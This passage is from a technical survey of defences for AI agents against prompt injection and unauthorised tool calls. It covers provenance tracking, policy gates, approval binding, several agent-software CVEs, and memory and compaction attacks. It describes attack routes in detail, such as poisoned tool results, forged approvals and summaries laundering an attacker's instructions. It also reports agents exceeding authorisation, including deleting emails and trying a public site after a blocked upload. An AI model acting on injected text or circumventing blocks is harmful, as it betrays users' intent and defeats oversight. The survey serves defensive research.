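*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, which allows outside text to suggest an action but not to authorise it. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice". The agent has to search for the report to get the file's identifier, but the search result also contains a request to "send a copy of the report to attacker@example.com". The agent should use the identifier and ignore the request, although both came from the same tool.

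SARA first turns the user's request into a contract. Each entry describes an effect the user permits by specifying the operation, the objects or people it may involve, and any values the user supplied. Here the contract would permit sending the quarterly report to Alice. It doesn't list the tool calls in advance, since the user can't know how the agent will find the file.

A component called the Action Probe then checks whether the text of each tool result could prompt an agent to act, not whether it is malicious. The probe receives the result and the list of available tools, but not the user's goal. An address in a contact list is ordinary data, but the same address in a request to forward a report is part of a suggested action. SARA records the suggested tool, argument and value.

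Once the Probe has found a suggestion, SARA fully reviews every later call that has side effects. It allows a call $c$ only if three conditions hold:

$$\mathrm{Auth}(c) = G(c) \land C(c) \land A(c)$$

Goal support, $G$, means that the operation and its target fall within the contract. Chain support, $C$, means that everything the call depends on came from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded. Argument support, $A$, means that each value comes from the user's request, from one of those earlier calls, or from a default that doesn't expand what the agent may do.

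The email to Alice passes because the user named her and the agent got the file's identifier from a successful search for the report. The copy to attacker@example.com fails because the contract doesn't include that recipient and only the suggestion supports using the address.

Suppose the agent then looks up attacker@example.com in an address book and gets a record that contains it. The address now appears in the result of a successful call, which would normally count as support. SARA doesn't count it because the address first arrived in an outsider's suggestion. Under this rule, called No-History-Promotion, repeating the address in the history can't authorise it, though the user's own request still could.

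### SARA's results and cost

The paper tested SARA on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on information the agent finds while working. The tests included 3,528 attacks on AgentDojo and 5,202 on AgentDyn:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | CaMeL | SARA | Tasks completed without attack, no defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.79% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 72.46% | 40.94% | 66.67% |
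| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.28% | 0.28% | 0.62% | 87.68% | 71.74% | 81.16% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.07% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 65.01% | 25.30% | 56.03% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.91% | 0.21% | 0.63% | 78.96% | 49.41% | 67.14% |

CaMeL allowed slightly fewer attacks in three of the four comparisons, but SARA completed far more tasks. Under attack, agents with SARA completed at least as many tasks as undefended agents, because the injected text diverted them less often. SARA reduced task completion more for some other models. With no attack, Llama 3.3 70B completed 51.54% of AgentDyn's tasks without SARA and 38.30% with it.

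Removing parts of SARA shows that the argument check matters. Without its veto, attack success with GPT-4o-mini rose to 2.49% on AgentDojo and 2.73% on AgentDyn. Without No-History-Promotion, attack success rose to 0.65% and 0.75%. Removing the record of successful calls didn't help attackers, but the agent completed 10 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks under attack because SARA could no longer confirm details such as file identifiers.

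In the attack tests with GPT-4o-mini, SARA increased the total input to the models by a factor of 1.91 on AgentDojo and 2.21 on AgentDyn. Part of the increase comes from SARA's own model calls, which averaged 2.42 per task on AgentDojo and 4.91 on AgentDyn. The rest comes from the agent planning again after SARA rejects a call.

### How much each system relies on a model's judgement

PACT's final check is a fixed comparison of labels and took less than 272 microseconds in 99% of measurements. A company can write the contracts itself and correct them when they are wrong. In a week-long trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes, and PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 harmless calls. The automatic version relies on a model when an argument's provenance is unclear, but most of those arguments don't carry authority.

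SARA depends on semantic judgements to interpret the user's request, classify what each tool does, find suggestions in outside text and decide whether later calls have enough support. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* states that SARA offers no formal guarantee and that its judgements can be wrong in either direction.

The Probe seems the weakest point, because it has to read text the attacker wrote. Until the Probe finds a suggestion, SARA lets calls run without a full review, so an attacker who gets past it may avoid the later checks too. In a test without the Probe, 3.37% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 3.02% on AgentDyn. But that version still reviewed every call with side effects, so the test doesn't show what happens when the Probe misses an attack and the review never starts. The researchers also used four existing ways of wording an injection and didn't adapt them to get past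 the Probe.

PACT and SARA differ in how they handle the earlier invoice with the false notice of a new account number. PACT's default rule blocks the payment because the account number is a target from an outside document. It would also block a payment to the real account number if that number came from the invoice. SARA can accept account numbers that the agent finds while working, so the agent can pay genuine invoices. But if the notice only states the new number and doesn't tell anyone to act, the Probe may treat it as ordinary data, and the agent may pay the attacker.

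*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a system called AuthGraph. A model that sees only the user's request and the list of tools decides which tools may supply each important argument. If the user asks for a flight and a hotel, the flight code must come from the flight search. If an attacker puts a false flight code in a hotel listing and the agent tries to book it, AuthGraph blocks the booking because the code isn't in the flight search's results. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1% while the agent completed 76% of tasks. It does not protect against an attacker who changes the flight search's own results.

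### Whether a vague request shows what the user authorised

A user asks an agent to "send the Q3 summary to my manager". The agent looks in the company directory and picks legal-team@company.com instead of manager@company.com. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the directory is a trusted source, but the user didn't authorise that recipient.

Both addresses came from a directory lookup, which is a tool result, so they have the same provenance label. PACT's default minimum trust level for a recipient is higher than that, so PACT would reject both. If a developer lowers the minimum to TOOL_OUTPUT, PACT accepts both. No trust threshold can separate them, just as no decision about the whole call could separate the legitimate email from the malicious one.

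Ameur and colleagues built IntentFlow to compare each authority-bearing value with what the user asked for. A model writes a contract listing the values the user authorised, and a handwritten directory translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. In 50 cases where a trusted source supplied a wrong value, IntentFlow blocked every one, while a check based only on provenance allowed them all. A stricter rule that required the value to appear word for word in the request also blocked all 50, but it rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks because users had referred to people or servers indirectly.

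These tests supplied IntentFlow with contracts written in advance, so they don't show that a model can work out what the user authorised. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the contracts for 400 tasks, none of the decisions changed, but the researchers warn that those tasks were not a hard test of writing contracts. When requests referred to servers that IntentFlow couldn't identify, it completed only 14 of 30 harmless tasks. Asking the user about unclear cases raised this to 28, assuming the user always answers correctly. In the main benchmark, 24 of 32 attacks on content arguments still succeeded.

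Measuring what influenced an agent's action doesn't establish whether the user authorised it either. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice without giving her account number. A banking tool supplies the number, which has to influence the payment, but the user chose Alice. The researchers compared pairs of identical, authorised actions in which a needed value came from the user in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. In all 24 pairs, an influence-based score made the action look more like an attack when the tool supplied the value. On average, this harmless change moved the score more than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one did.

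Recent models still have trouble staying within what a request permits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In one example, a user asks which emails to archive or delete, and the agent deletes some itself. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

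The benchmark measures what agents do, not how well they write contracts, and an agent may understand a limit and still exceed it. The scoring suggests that writing the contract is harder than checking actions against it. A model judge given a list of each task's unauthorised actions agreed with a person on 97% of 100 sampled runs. PACT, SARA and IntentFlow have no such list unless someone writes one, and a company can cover only part of it with fixed limits such as a list of permitted recipients.

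Agents that asked the user before finishing a task did something unauthorised in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the software around it, the reasoning effort and the type of work, but the study can't show that asking caused it. Some requests are too ambiguous to carry out without asking. "Suggest which emails to delete" doesn't permit deletion, but "clean up my inbox" might, and only the user knows which emails it covers.

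## How a policy gate controls actions before they take effect

A company can limit which accounts may receive a payout or how large a refund may be without working out what each user meant. A policy gate is a component outside the model that enforces these limits by checking each proposed action before it takes effect. The model writes a tool call, the gate compares it with rules the model can't change, and the tool runs only if the gate allows it.

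*Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists the requirements for a policy gate. It must give the same decision for the same inputs, which rules out a language model as the judge. It must reach a decision on every valid call, and it must refuse the call if the agent's credentials have expired or the rules are unavailable. No call may run without the gate's permission, and the gate must write a signed log entry for each decision.

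Complete mediation is the rule that no call may run without permission, and enforcing it depends on who holds the credentials. If the agent's process holds the payment key, injected text could lead the agent to run a script that uses the key directly, bypassing the gate. The gate, or a service behind it, should therefore hold the key. In the access-request assistant that Biometric Update describes, the agent could only check who had access, and a separate service held the credential for changing access.

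*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that nothing a model writes can cause a refused action to run if the gate is correct and covers every action. The proof relies mostly on these assumptions, and it doesn't limit what the model attempts. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), GPT-5.1 attempted a forbidden call in every trial with a forged record in its context, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. For both models, a runtime that rejects calls without a valid token reduces unauthorised executions to zero by construction.

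### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Most agent software lets developers choose which tools a model can use. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating, although it has little to do with Hardy's capabilities. Per-call authorization decides whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. Checking the type of each argument isn't enough, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a merchant's.

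In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LlamaIndex, LangChain and its companion LangGraph, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of them checks a call's values against a policy before running the tool. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks the format of the arguments, and runs it. LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions and the permissions of the Stripe key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

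The audit covers specific versions and their default settings. Developers can add checks, and Stripe's remote server, whose code isn't public, may have its own. Mellafe Zuvic presents the results as gaps that developers need to fill, not as newly discovered vulnerabilities.

Vercel's AI SDK, another toolkit for building agents, similarly runs tools automatically unless the developer adds a rule, according to its *Tool Approvals* documentation. One example rule in the documentation refuses payments by users who aren't administrators and asks for approval of payments above 1,000. The rule doesn't check the recipient, so a poisoned email could still cause an administrator's agent to send 1,000 to a stranger.

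How often a gate has to intervene depends on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, the injected text presented the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o-mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did.

### A payout request in ScopeGate

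Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, ScopeGate, checks calls against a policy that the operator writes. A merchant's policy might look like this:

```
update_payout_account
    account:     acct_MERCHANT_001 only
    repeat key:  required

issue_refund
    amount:      0 to 500
    repeat key:  required
```

Suppose the agent reads a message claiming that the merchant has changed banks, and proposes `update_payout_account(account=acct_ATTACKER_999)`. ScopeGate applies its checks in order:

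1. Tool: the policy lists `update_payout_account`, so the call continues. ScopeGate would refuse a tool that isn't in the policy, including a misspelled name.
2. Permitted values: the attacker's account isn't on the list, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. Money ceiling: for a payment or refund, the amount must be an ordinary number within the permitted range.
4. Protection against repeats: the surrounding software must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a second copy of the same request.
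5. Default refusal: ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every check, and it treats any error during the checks as a refusal.

Mellafe Zuvic sent this call to a simulated merchant through LangChain's default path, and the payout account changed. ScopeGate blocked the same call at the second check.

ScopeGate allowed none of a fixed set of 48 attempts to get around the rules, which used methods such as altered spellings and strange amounts. A GLM-5.2 model then had 40 tries, with ScopeGate's reasons for refusing as feedback. Of these, 29 were unauthorised calls, which ScopeGate refused, nine were malformed, and two were harmless. ScopeGate allowed all ten calls in a separate harmless set. In a payment scenario, Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America, proposed an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused each one.

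The fixed tests did find a bug in an earlier version. Computers use a special value called NaN, "not a number", for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any comparison of size with NaN is false, so the first check below lets it through:

```
if amount > ceiling: refuse

if not (finite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= ceiling): refuse
```

The second line is the corrected check. It requires proof that the amount is acceptable instead of looking for a reason to reject it.

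This is a preprint by a single author, who designed the gate and wrote the fixed tests. The results show that ScopeGate handled the cases its author thought of, plus those that one model found in 40 tries. Ten harmless calls are also too few to show that it rarely blocks legitimate work. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still have roughly a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

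The published algorithm also checks each refund separately and keeps no running total, so an agent could issue ten refunds of 499 under a ceiling of 500. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a gateway that limits the number and total value of actions over a period. They also tested the reference software for Google's Agent Payments Protocol and found that it enforces a total budget only if the developer stores and adds up earlier payments.

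### Keeping the rules out of the model's reach

The list of permitted accounts protects the merchant only if the model can't add to it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. If an agent could approve a new account after reading an invoice, the false notice that corrupts the payment could corrupt the list too.

One example is a tool for running shell commands in Strands, AWS's open-source software for building agents. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), the tool asked a person to approve each command, but the model could turn off this approval step by setting one of the tool's arguments. Injected text could therefore lead the model to skip the approval. AWS fixed this in version 0.8.0 of the tools package.

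A rule can also miss an argument that matters. The web-request tool in the same package let an operator limit which hosts received a credential, but AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) reports that the model could also set the proxy, a server that relays the request. Checking the host's name doesn't control where the credential goes if the model can choose the proxy.

Writing rules takes work, so *NOMOS* (2026) uses a language model to translate a company's written policy into rules. This breaks Mellafe Zuvic's requirement, but the model reads the company's own document, not an attacker's, so the main danger is a missing or mistaken rule. A hosted model produced 15 rules for $1.02, and a check dropped one when the rules were loaded. The gate then takes about 3 microseconds per decision and makes no model calls. By comparison, a model reviewing each change made 347 calls over 250 simulated tasks.

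Designers also have to choose what happens when the gate fails. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) let the call proceed so that faulty checks don't block legitimate work. That may be reasonable for catching an agent's honest mistakes, but it is dangerous against an attacker, who can get past a check by finding an input that crashes it.

### Proposing a change and committing it

Gates can also review changes that are too complicated for a list of permitted values to describe well. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and cloud services, separates the power to draft a change from the power to apply it. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* calls this a propose-commit split. The model drafts a diff, which lists the exact differences between the old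 and new versions, and the gate decides whether to apply it.

Suppose a web service slows down after an update. The agent reads the logs and recent changes, then proposes sending traffic to a different group of servers. Software outside the model checks whether the proposal follows company policy and preserves conditions that must always hold, such as a private network being unreachable from the internet. A person reviews the change if it could affect many users.

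The system then makes a canary release, which applies the change to a small part of the service first. If errors or delays exceed a limit the operators set beforehand, the system restores the previous version. Otherwise, it extends the change in stages. This can catch problems that the earlier checks couldn't predict before those problems affect more than a few users.

Rollback can restore a server setting but can't undo an email that someone has already read. A company can hold a payment for an hour before releasing it, but may be unable to recover the money afterwards. Staged release also depends on accurate measurements. Help Net Security warns that attackers who can influence logs and metrics can mislead an agent, and they might interfere with an automatic rollback in the same way.

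Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change live systems. Some of the support for gates comes from older network-checking tools that researchers tested without a language model. Those tools may detect bad configurations reliably, but this doesn't show that an agent using them will run a network safely.

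### What the log has to record

After a wrong payment, an investigator needs to know who asked for it, what anyone approved and what actually ran. The log entry in *Before the Tool Call* contains the agent, tool, arguments, decision, time and signature. That explains what the gate did, but not necessarily whose request led to the call or whether the payment went through. A fuller record might look like this:

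```
r-218  request    manager: "refund order 5512"
r-218  proposed   issue_refund(order=5512, amount=40)
r-218  approved   by manager, this call only, until 14:05
r-218  decision   allowed under policy version 12
r-218  executed   14:03, payment reference 90417
```

The shared number lets the investigator follow one request through several services. The record should also include refusals, since they may be the first sign of an attack. Biometric Update recommends keeping them in a log that the agent can't edit, with a link to the original request.

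According to the article, once a request is approved, the service that grants access reads the approved account and access level from the stored request, not from the agent. It also rechecks that the employee is eligible and that the approver still has authority, since either may have changed while the request was waiting. If the agent files a request but receives no reply, it can resend the identical request and get the original tracking number without creating a second request.

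Kodathala and colleagues link their log entries with keyed hashes, so anyone who alters an old entry without the key leaves a detectable break. None of the ten agent runtimes they examined produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. The usual record is an unsigned flag, which anyone who can edit the stored data could change.

### Calls and approvals that nobody made

A gate also has to check that the model proposed a call and that a person approved it. In August 2026, the security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel. According to The Hacker News (2026), the affected software treated any data in the format of a tool call as coming from the model. In some cases the model never ran, so the instructions and filters around it had no effect.

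AWS's flaw was in Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for running agents. *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that an authenticated user could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the service could run it without going through the model. Before a request reaches the agent, AWS now rejects any tool call that the user supplied in the last message. The fix covers all requests to the service, and customers don't have to do anything.

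The Hacker News found a similar path still in the open-source Strands code on 5 August. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* documents this behaviour and tells developers to build the message history from their own application's data. If they have to accept a history from elsewhere, they should remove tool calls from the end. Even then, a forged tool result earlier in the history can mislead the model.

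Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers require a person's confirmation before a tool runs. An attacker who could add events to a session's history could forge that confirmation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, ADK didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that it required confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Version 2.5.0 added these checks in July. It also rejects tool calls in messages written by users, which closed a separate attack path in an optional mode for resuming tasks.

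Vercel's flaw affected software that runs the coding agents Codex and OpenCode inside a sandbox. A relay lets the agent use tools outside the sandbox, such as one that looks up secrets. The relay accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper program. Anyone could supply that path, like the file name at Tymshare, so malicious code already in the sandbox could make requests too.

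According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, version 1.0.29 of the Codex package removes this test. The relay now requires a short-lived, single-use authorization that exactly matches the tool name and input of a call it observed the model make. NVD also lists the same fix in version 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package. The Hacker News reports that the vendors' advisories don't address whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes.

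ScopeGate's list of accounts would stop a forged payout to the attacker whether or not a model had produced the call. It wouldn't stop a forged refund within the permitted amount, so a gate needs to check the origin of a call as well as its values. Vercel's fix confirms only that the model made the call, and a poisoned email can lead a model to make a call that the user never wanted.

Vercel's AI SDK also had a problem with forged approvals. In its usual chat setup, the server rebuilds the conversation from messages that the user's browser sends, so a user could invent an approval and choose arguments for a tool that runs with the server's authority. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202* describes the June fix, which makes the server recheck the arguments' format, check whether the tool needs approval, and verify a signature if the developer has configured a secret key. Without that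 key, a user can still forge an approval for a call that passes the other checks.

The signature covers the tool's name, the call's identifier and its arguments. The software originally joined these fields with line breaks, but a field could itself contain a line break, so a signature for one call could match another. For example, the name "pay" with the identifier "1, line break, 2" produced the same text as the name "pay, line break, 1" with the identifier "2". NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36* records a later fix that encodes the fields so that their boundaries are unambiguous.

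### Tying an approval to one action

Kodathala and colleagues propose two conditions for a useful approval. A compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must commit to exactly the action that runs. They borrow the second condition from European payment rules. The code a customer uses to authorise a remote payment must apply only to the amount and payee the customer sees, and changing either makes the code invalid.

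Their system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway writes the proposed call in a standard form and computes a digest $h$, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. The user's phone shows the call and signs a challenge

$$c = H(h, \mathrm{id}, n, g)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $\mathrm{id}$ identifies the approval and $n$ is a number used only once. If the user also chooses to allow similar calls in future, $g$ is the digest of that permission. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and executes its own stored copy of the call. If the agent sends different arguments after the approval, the gateway refuses them. Approvals also expire.

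The gateway writes the approval screen from the stored call, since an agent describing its own action could leave something out. Kodathala and colleagues tested this screen with 15 language models acting as approvers. In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent added a hidden second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw the gateway's screen, which listed both addresses. Across all attacks, the gateway's screen raised the share that the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

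Many existing runtimes don't bind approvals this tightly. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding the researchers could measure, three executed only the approved call, one did so only partly, and four allowed someone to change the call after approval. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected changed arguments, while LangGraph ran the call with whatever arguments were in its saved state when the task resumed. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state allowed an action to run twice on one approval.

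No people took part in these tests, and the researchers designed ASU themselves. They report that requiring a phone added no measurable protection over a trusted screen on the agent's computer. ASU remained vulnerable to flooding, in which an agent sends request after request until someone agrees. With a simulated human approver, 45% to 60% of these attacks succeeded even though ASU limits the rate of requests.

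### Approval fatigue

An exact approval screen helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

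Anthropic's auto mode, which uses a classifier to review each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The overlap Anthropic reports implies that 110 commands got past both the tester and the classifier. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk. Auto mode isn't strictly a policy gate, because it relies on a classifier that can be wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

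Reports from ordinary use also suggest that people stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. So a long record of approvals may reflect habit more than trust.

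Asking less often, about larger decisions, may help. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. PRUDENTIA's endorsements, described earlier, also replace several approvals with one. A sandbox can make many questions unnecessary by limiting the damage an action can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

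*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to frequent permission prompts is often a language model that reviews actions and gives users little control. Fixed rules could handle many routine cases without prompting the user or relying on a model, but someone has to write those rules.

### When the permitted values are open-ended

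Although a merchant can list its own payout accounts, nobody can list every acceptable email or useful program. A gate can limit who receives an email and block known secrets, but it can't determine from a fixed rule whether the message is honest.

Commands are especially hard to judge. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. Even so, Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had a rule letting programs such as Python run without approval, and another 5% allowed every shell command. A gate that enforces these rules correctly still lets the agent do almost anything the user's account can do.

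Some harm also comes from a combination of permitted actions. An agent might copy customer records into a project folder and later make that folder public, though either step alone would be acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A gate could catch this case if it tracked the folder's contents, but not by checking only the second call's arguments, which are just a folder name and a sharing setting.

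Refusing a call may also lead the agent to try a different one. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A gate with fixed rules would have needed one for that site as well as for the drive, so its author would have had to anticipate the second route.

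## Which failures remain when origins are tracked and actions are gated

A company could combine the defences described so far by labelling everything its agent reads and sending every action through a policy gate. These defences depend on records of who said what and on rules that somebody wrote. The records or the rules can be wrong, and an agent can do harm even when both are right.

### When a summary replaces the user's words

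A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the runtime has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This step is called compaction. The summary mixes what the user said with text from emails, documents and web pages.

This is a problem for gates that take their rules from the user's request. Progent, for example, has a model read the latest user message and write a policy listing the permitted tools and arguments, which ordinary software then enforces. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the agent's software inserted the summary as a user message, where such a gate looks for the request.

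In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay an attacker. The agent tries to pay, and Progent blocks the payment because the user only asked a question. After compaction, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent uses the summary to write a new policy, which permits a single transfer, to the attacker's account.

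Progent's own integrations write the policy once per session, which would prevent this. But with a fixed policy, the agent completed the second task in only 7 of 60 two-task sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a policy for each request. The researchers therefore tested Progent with a new policy for each request. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a summary in the user's place led Progent to permit the attacker's payment in 17 of 30 cases. Progent never permitted the payment when the same summaries appeared as tool results.

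Newer models usually flag injected instructions when they write a summary. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged them in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. They rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user tells the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which gives a different account number but no instructions. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when GPT-5.5 wrote the policies. Policies based on the user's own messages never permitted this payment.

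Better summaries can't fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a system permits a payment to the account number in a document when a legitimate sender wrote it, and $p_A$ the probability when an attacker did. For a system that sees only text, with no record of who wrote which part, Fei and colleagues prove that

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where $P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are. If the attacker copies the landlord's usual notices perfectly, the distance is zero, and the system accepts the forged number as often as a real one.

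Under the proposed remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the gate reads only the user's original messages. The software tags each message using a secret key when it arrives and copies it word for word at each compaction. The gate permits an action only if every message is present, unaltered and in order. The check for missing messages stops an attacker from dropping one in which the user cancelled a payment.

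In 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions, seven attacks succeeded when the summary was presented as a user message and there was no gate. With the gate, no attacks succeeded when the agent read the summary. Agents completed 19 of the 40 tasks with the gate and the summary as a tool result, and 26 when they read the user's messages instead. Without compaction, they completed 27.

In October 2026, OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex's reviewer so that summaries no longer count as the user's words. The researchers built a filter on the same principle. The filter worked as well as their gate within a single process, but failed when an attacker replayed an old message through a file the agent could edit.

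Better engineering can therefore preserve what the user said, although the researchers have tested their gate only on replayed sessions, not in a finished product. Preserving the user's words isn't enough for a request such as "pay the account in the notice", because the notice determines which account is paid. The gate would then have to establish who sent the notice, for example by checking a digital signature.

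### Memory that outlasts the conversation

Agents that keep notes between tasks can lose track of sources in the same way. Once an agent has condensed its history into notes, a user's instruction and a stranger's claim can look the same, which *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls authority collapse.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tells an agent to send the customer list to an address whenever someone mentions backups. The agent writes this down in its own words. Weeks later the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list. An attacker can also get a trusted tool to repeat a false claim, or plant the claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm each other.

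Louck's system records an item's origin when the agent saves it, and rewording the item never raises its trust level. Anything the agent derives from untrusted text is also untrusted, and so is the output of any tool that received untrusted input. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes the same principle. The agent can still use untrusted notes in its answers, but a value from them can't determine a payment or similar action unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

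Louck tested all three routes on eight models. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 68% with a filter that scored how trustworthy each note looked, and 47% with a system that traced how the agent had derived each note. Louck's system stopped every attack, in 192 attempts per route, and allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. The comparison somewhat favours Louck's system because Louck built the rival defences as examples of their type. The one modelled on FIDES and CaMeL assumed everything in memory was clean, so it did no better than no defence.

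An agent's memory can also show permission that nobody gave, even without an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, had seven models keep notes on changing permissions in procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks. The notes wrongly showed permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. When they did, the models using the notes carried out the request in 99.0% of trials.

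An origin label may not catch errors in a note that came from a conversation with the right person, because the model may have misread what that person said or missed a later change. Stricter rules for memory help but also block legitimate work. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), citing Cerruti and colleagues' study, reports that withholding whole records reduces authorised use by up to 40 percentage points. It proposes labelling each claim separately, so that an untrusted claim remains available for the uses its source supports. Software can preserve the origin of a claim, but deciding whether "go ahead as we discussed" gave permission requires a judgement about what the speaker meant.

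### Permitted steps that combine into harm

A sequence of steps may be unsafe even if every step has the right labels and permissions. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* described how Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own software projects. The agents run automatically when someone proposes a change to a project.

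The leaks came from combinations of separate decisions. In Anthropic's pipeline, one component approved a command because it looked safe, and a later one published the output, as it normally did. Neither decision was wrong alone, but together they exposed secrets from the pipeline. Anthropic fixed each path Meged reported, and he kept finding others. In OpenAI's case, a later stage trusted material that an earlier stage had written. In Google's, the operator had set a restriction, but the software failed to enforce it when running a command.

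Meged recommends checking trust again wherever one stage uses another's output. A command that only reads data may be safe while its output stays private, but not if the next stage publishes it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) applies this idea to a database query followed by an update to a project on GitHub. It allows either action alone but blocks the update if database records would flow into it.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) uses a more general rule that lets a chain of tools do only what every tool's policy permits. This resembles IPC Inspection on Android and could similarly block useful combinations. The gate also has to see the whole sequence, but *AGATE* (2026) points out that a check on tool calls may miss effects that a remote service produces afterwards.

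Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that in 22 of 60 runs, an agent's actions were each permitted but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked each action against the user's task made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the actions in combination eliminated the failures.

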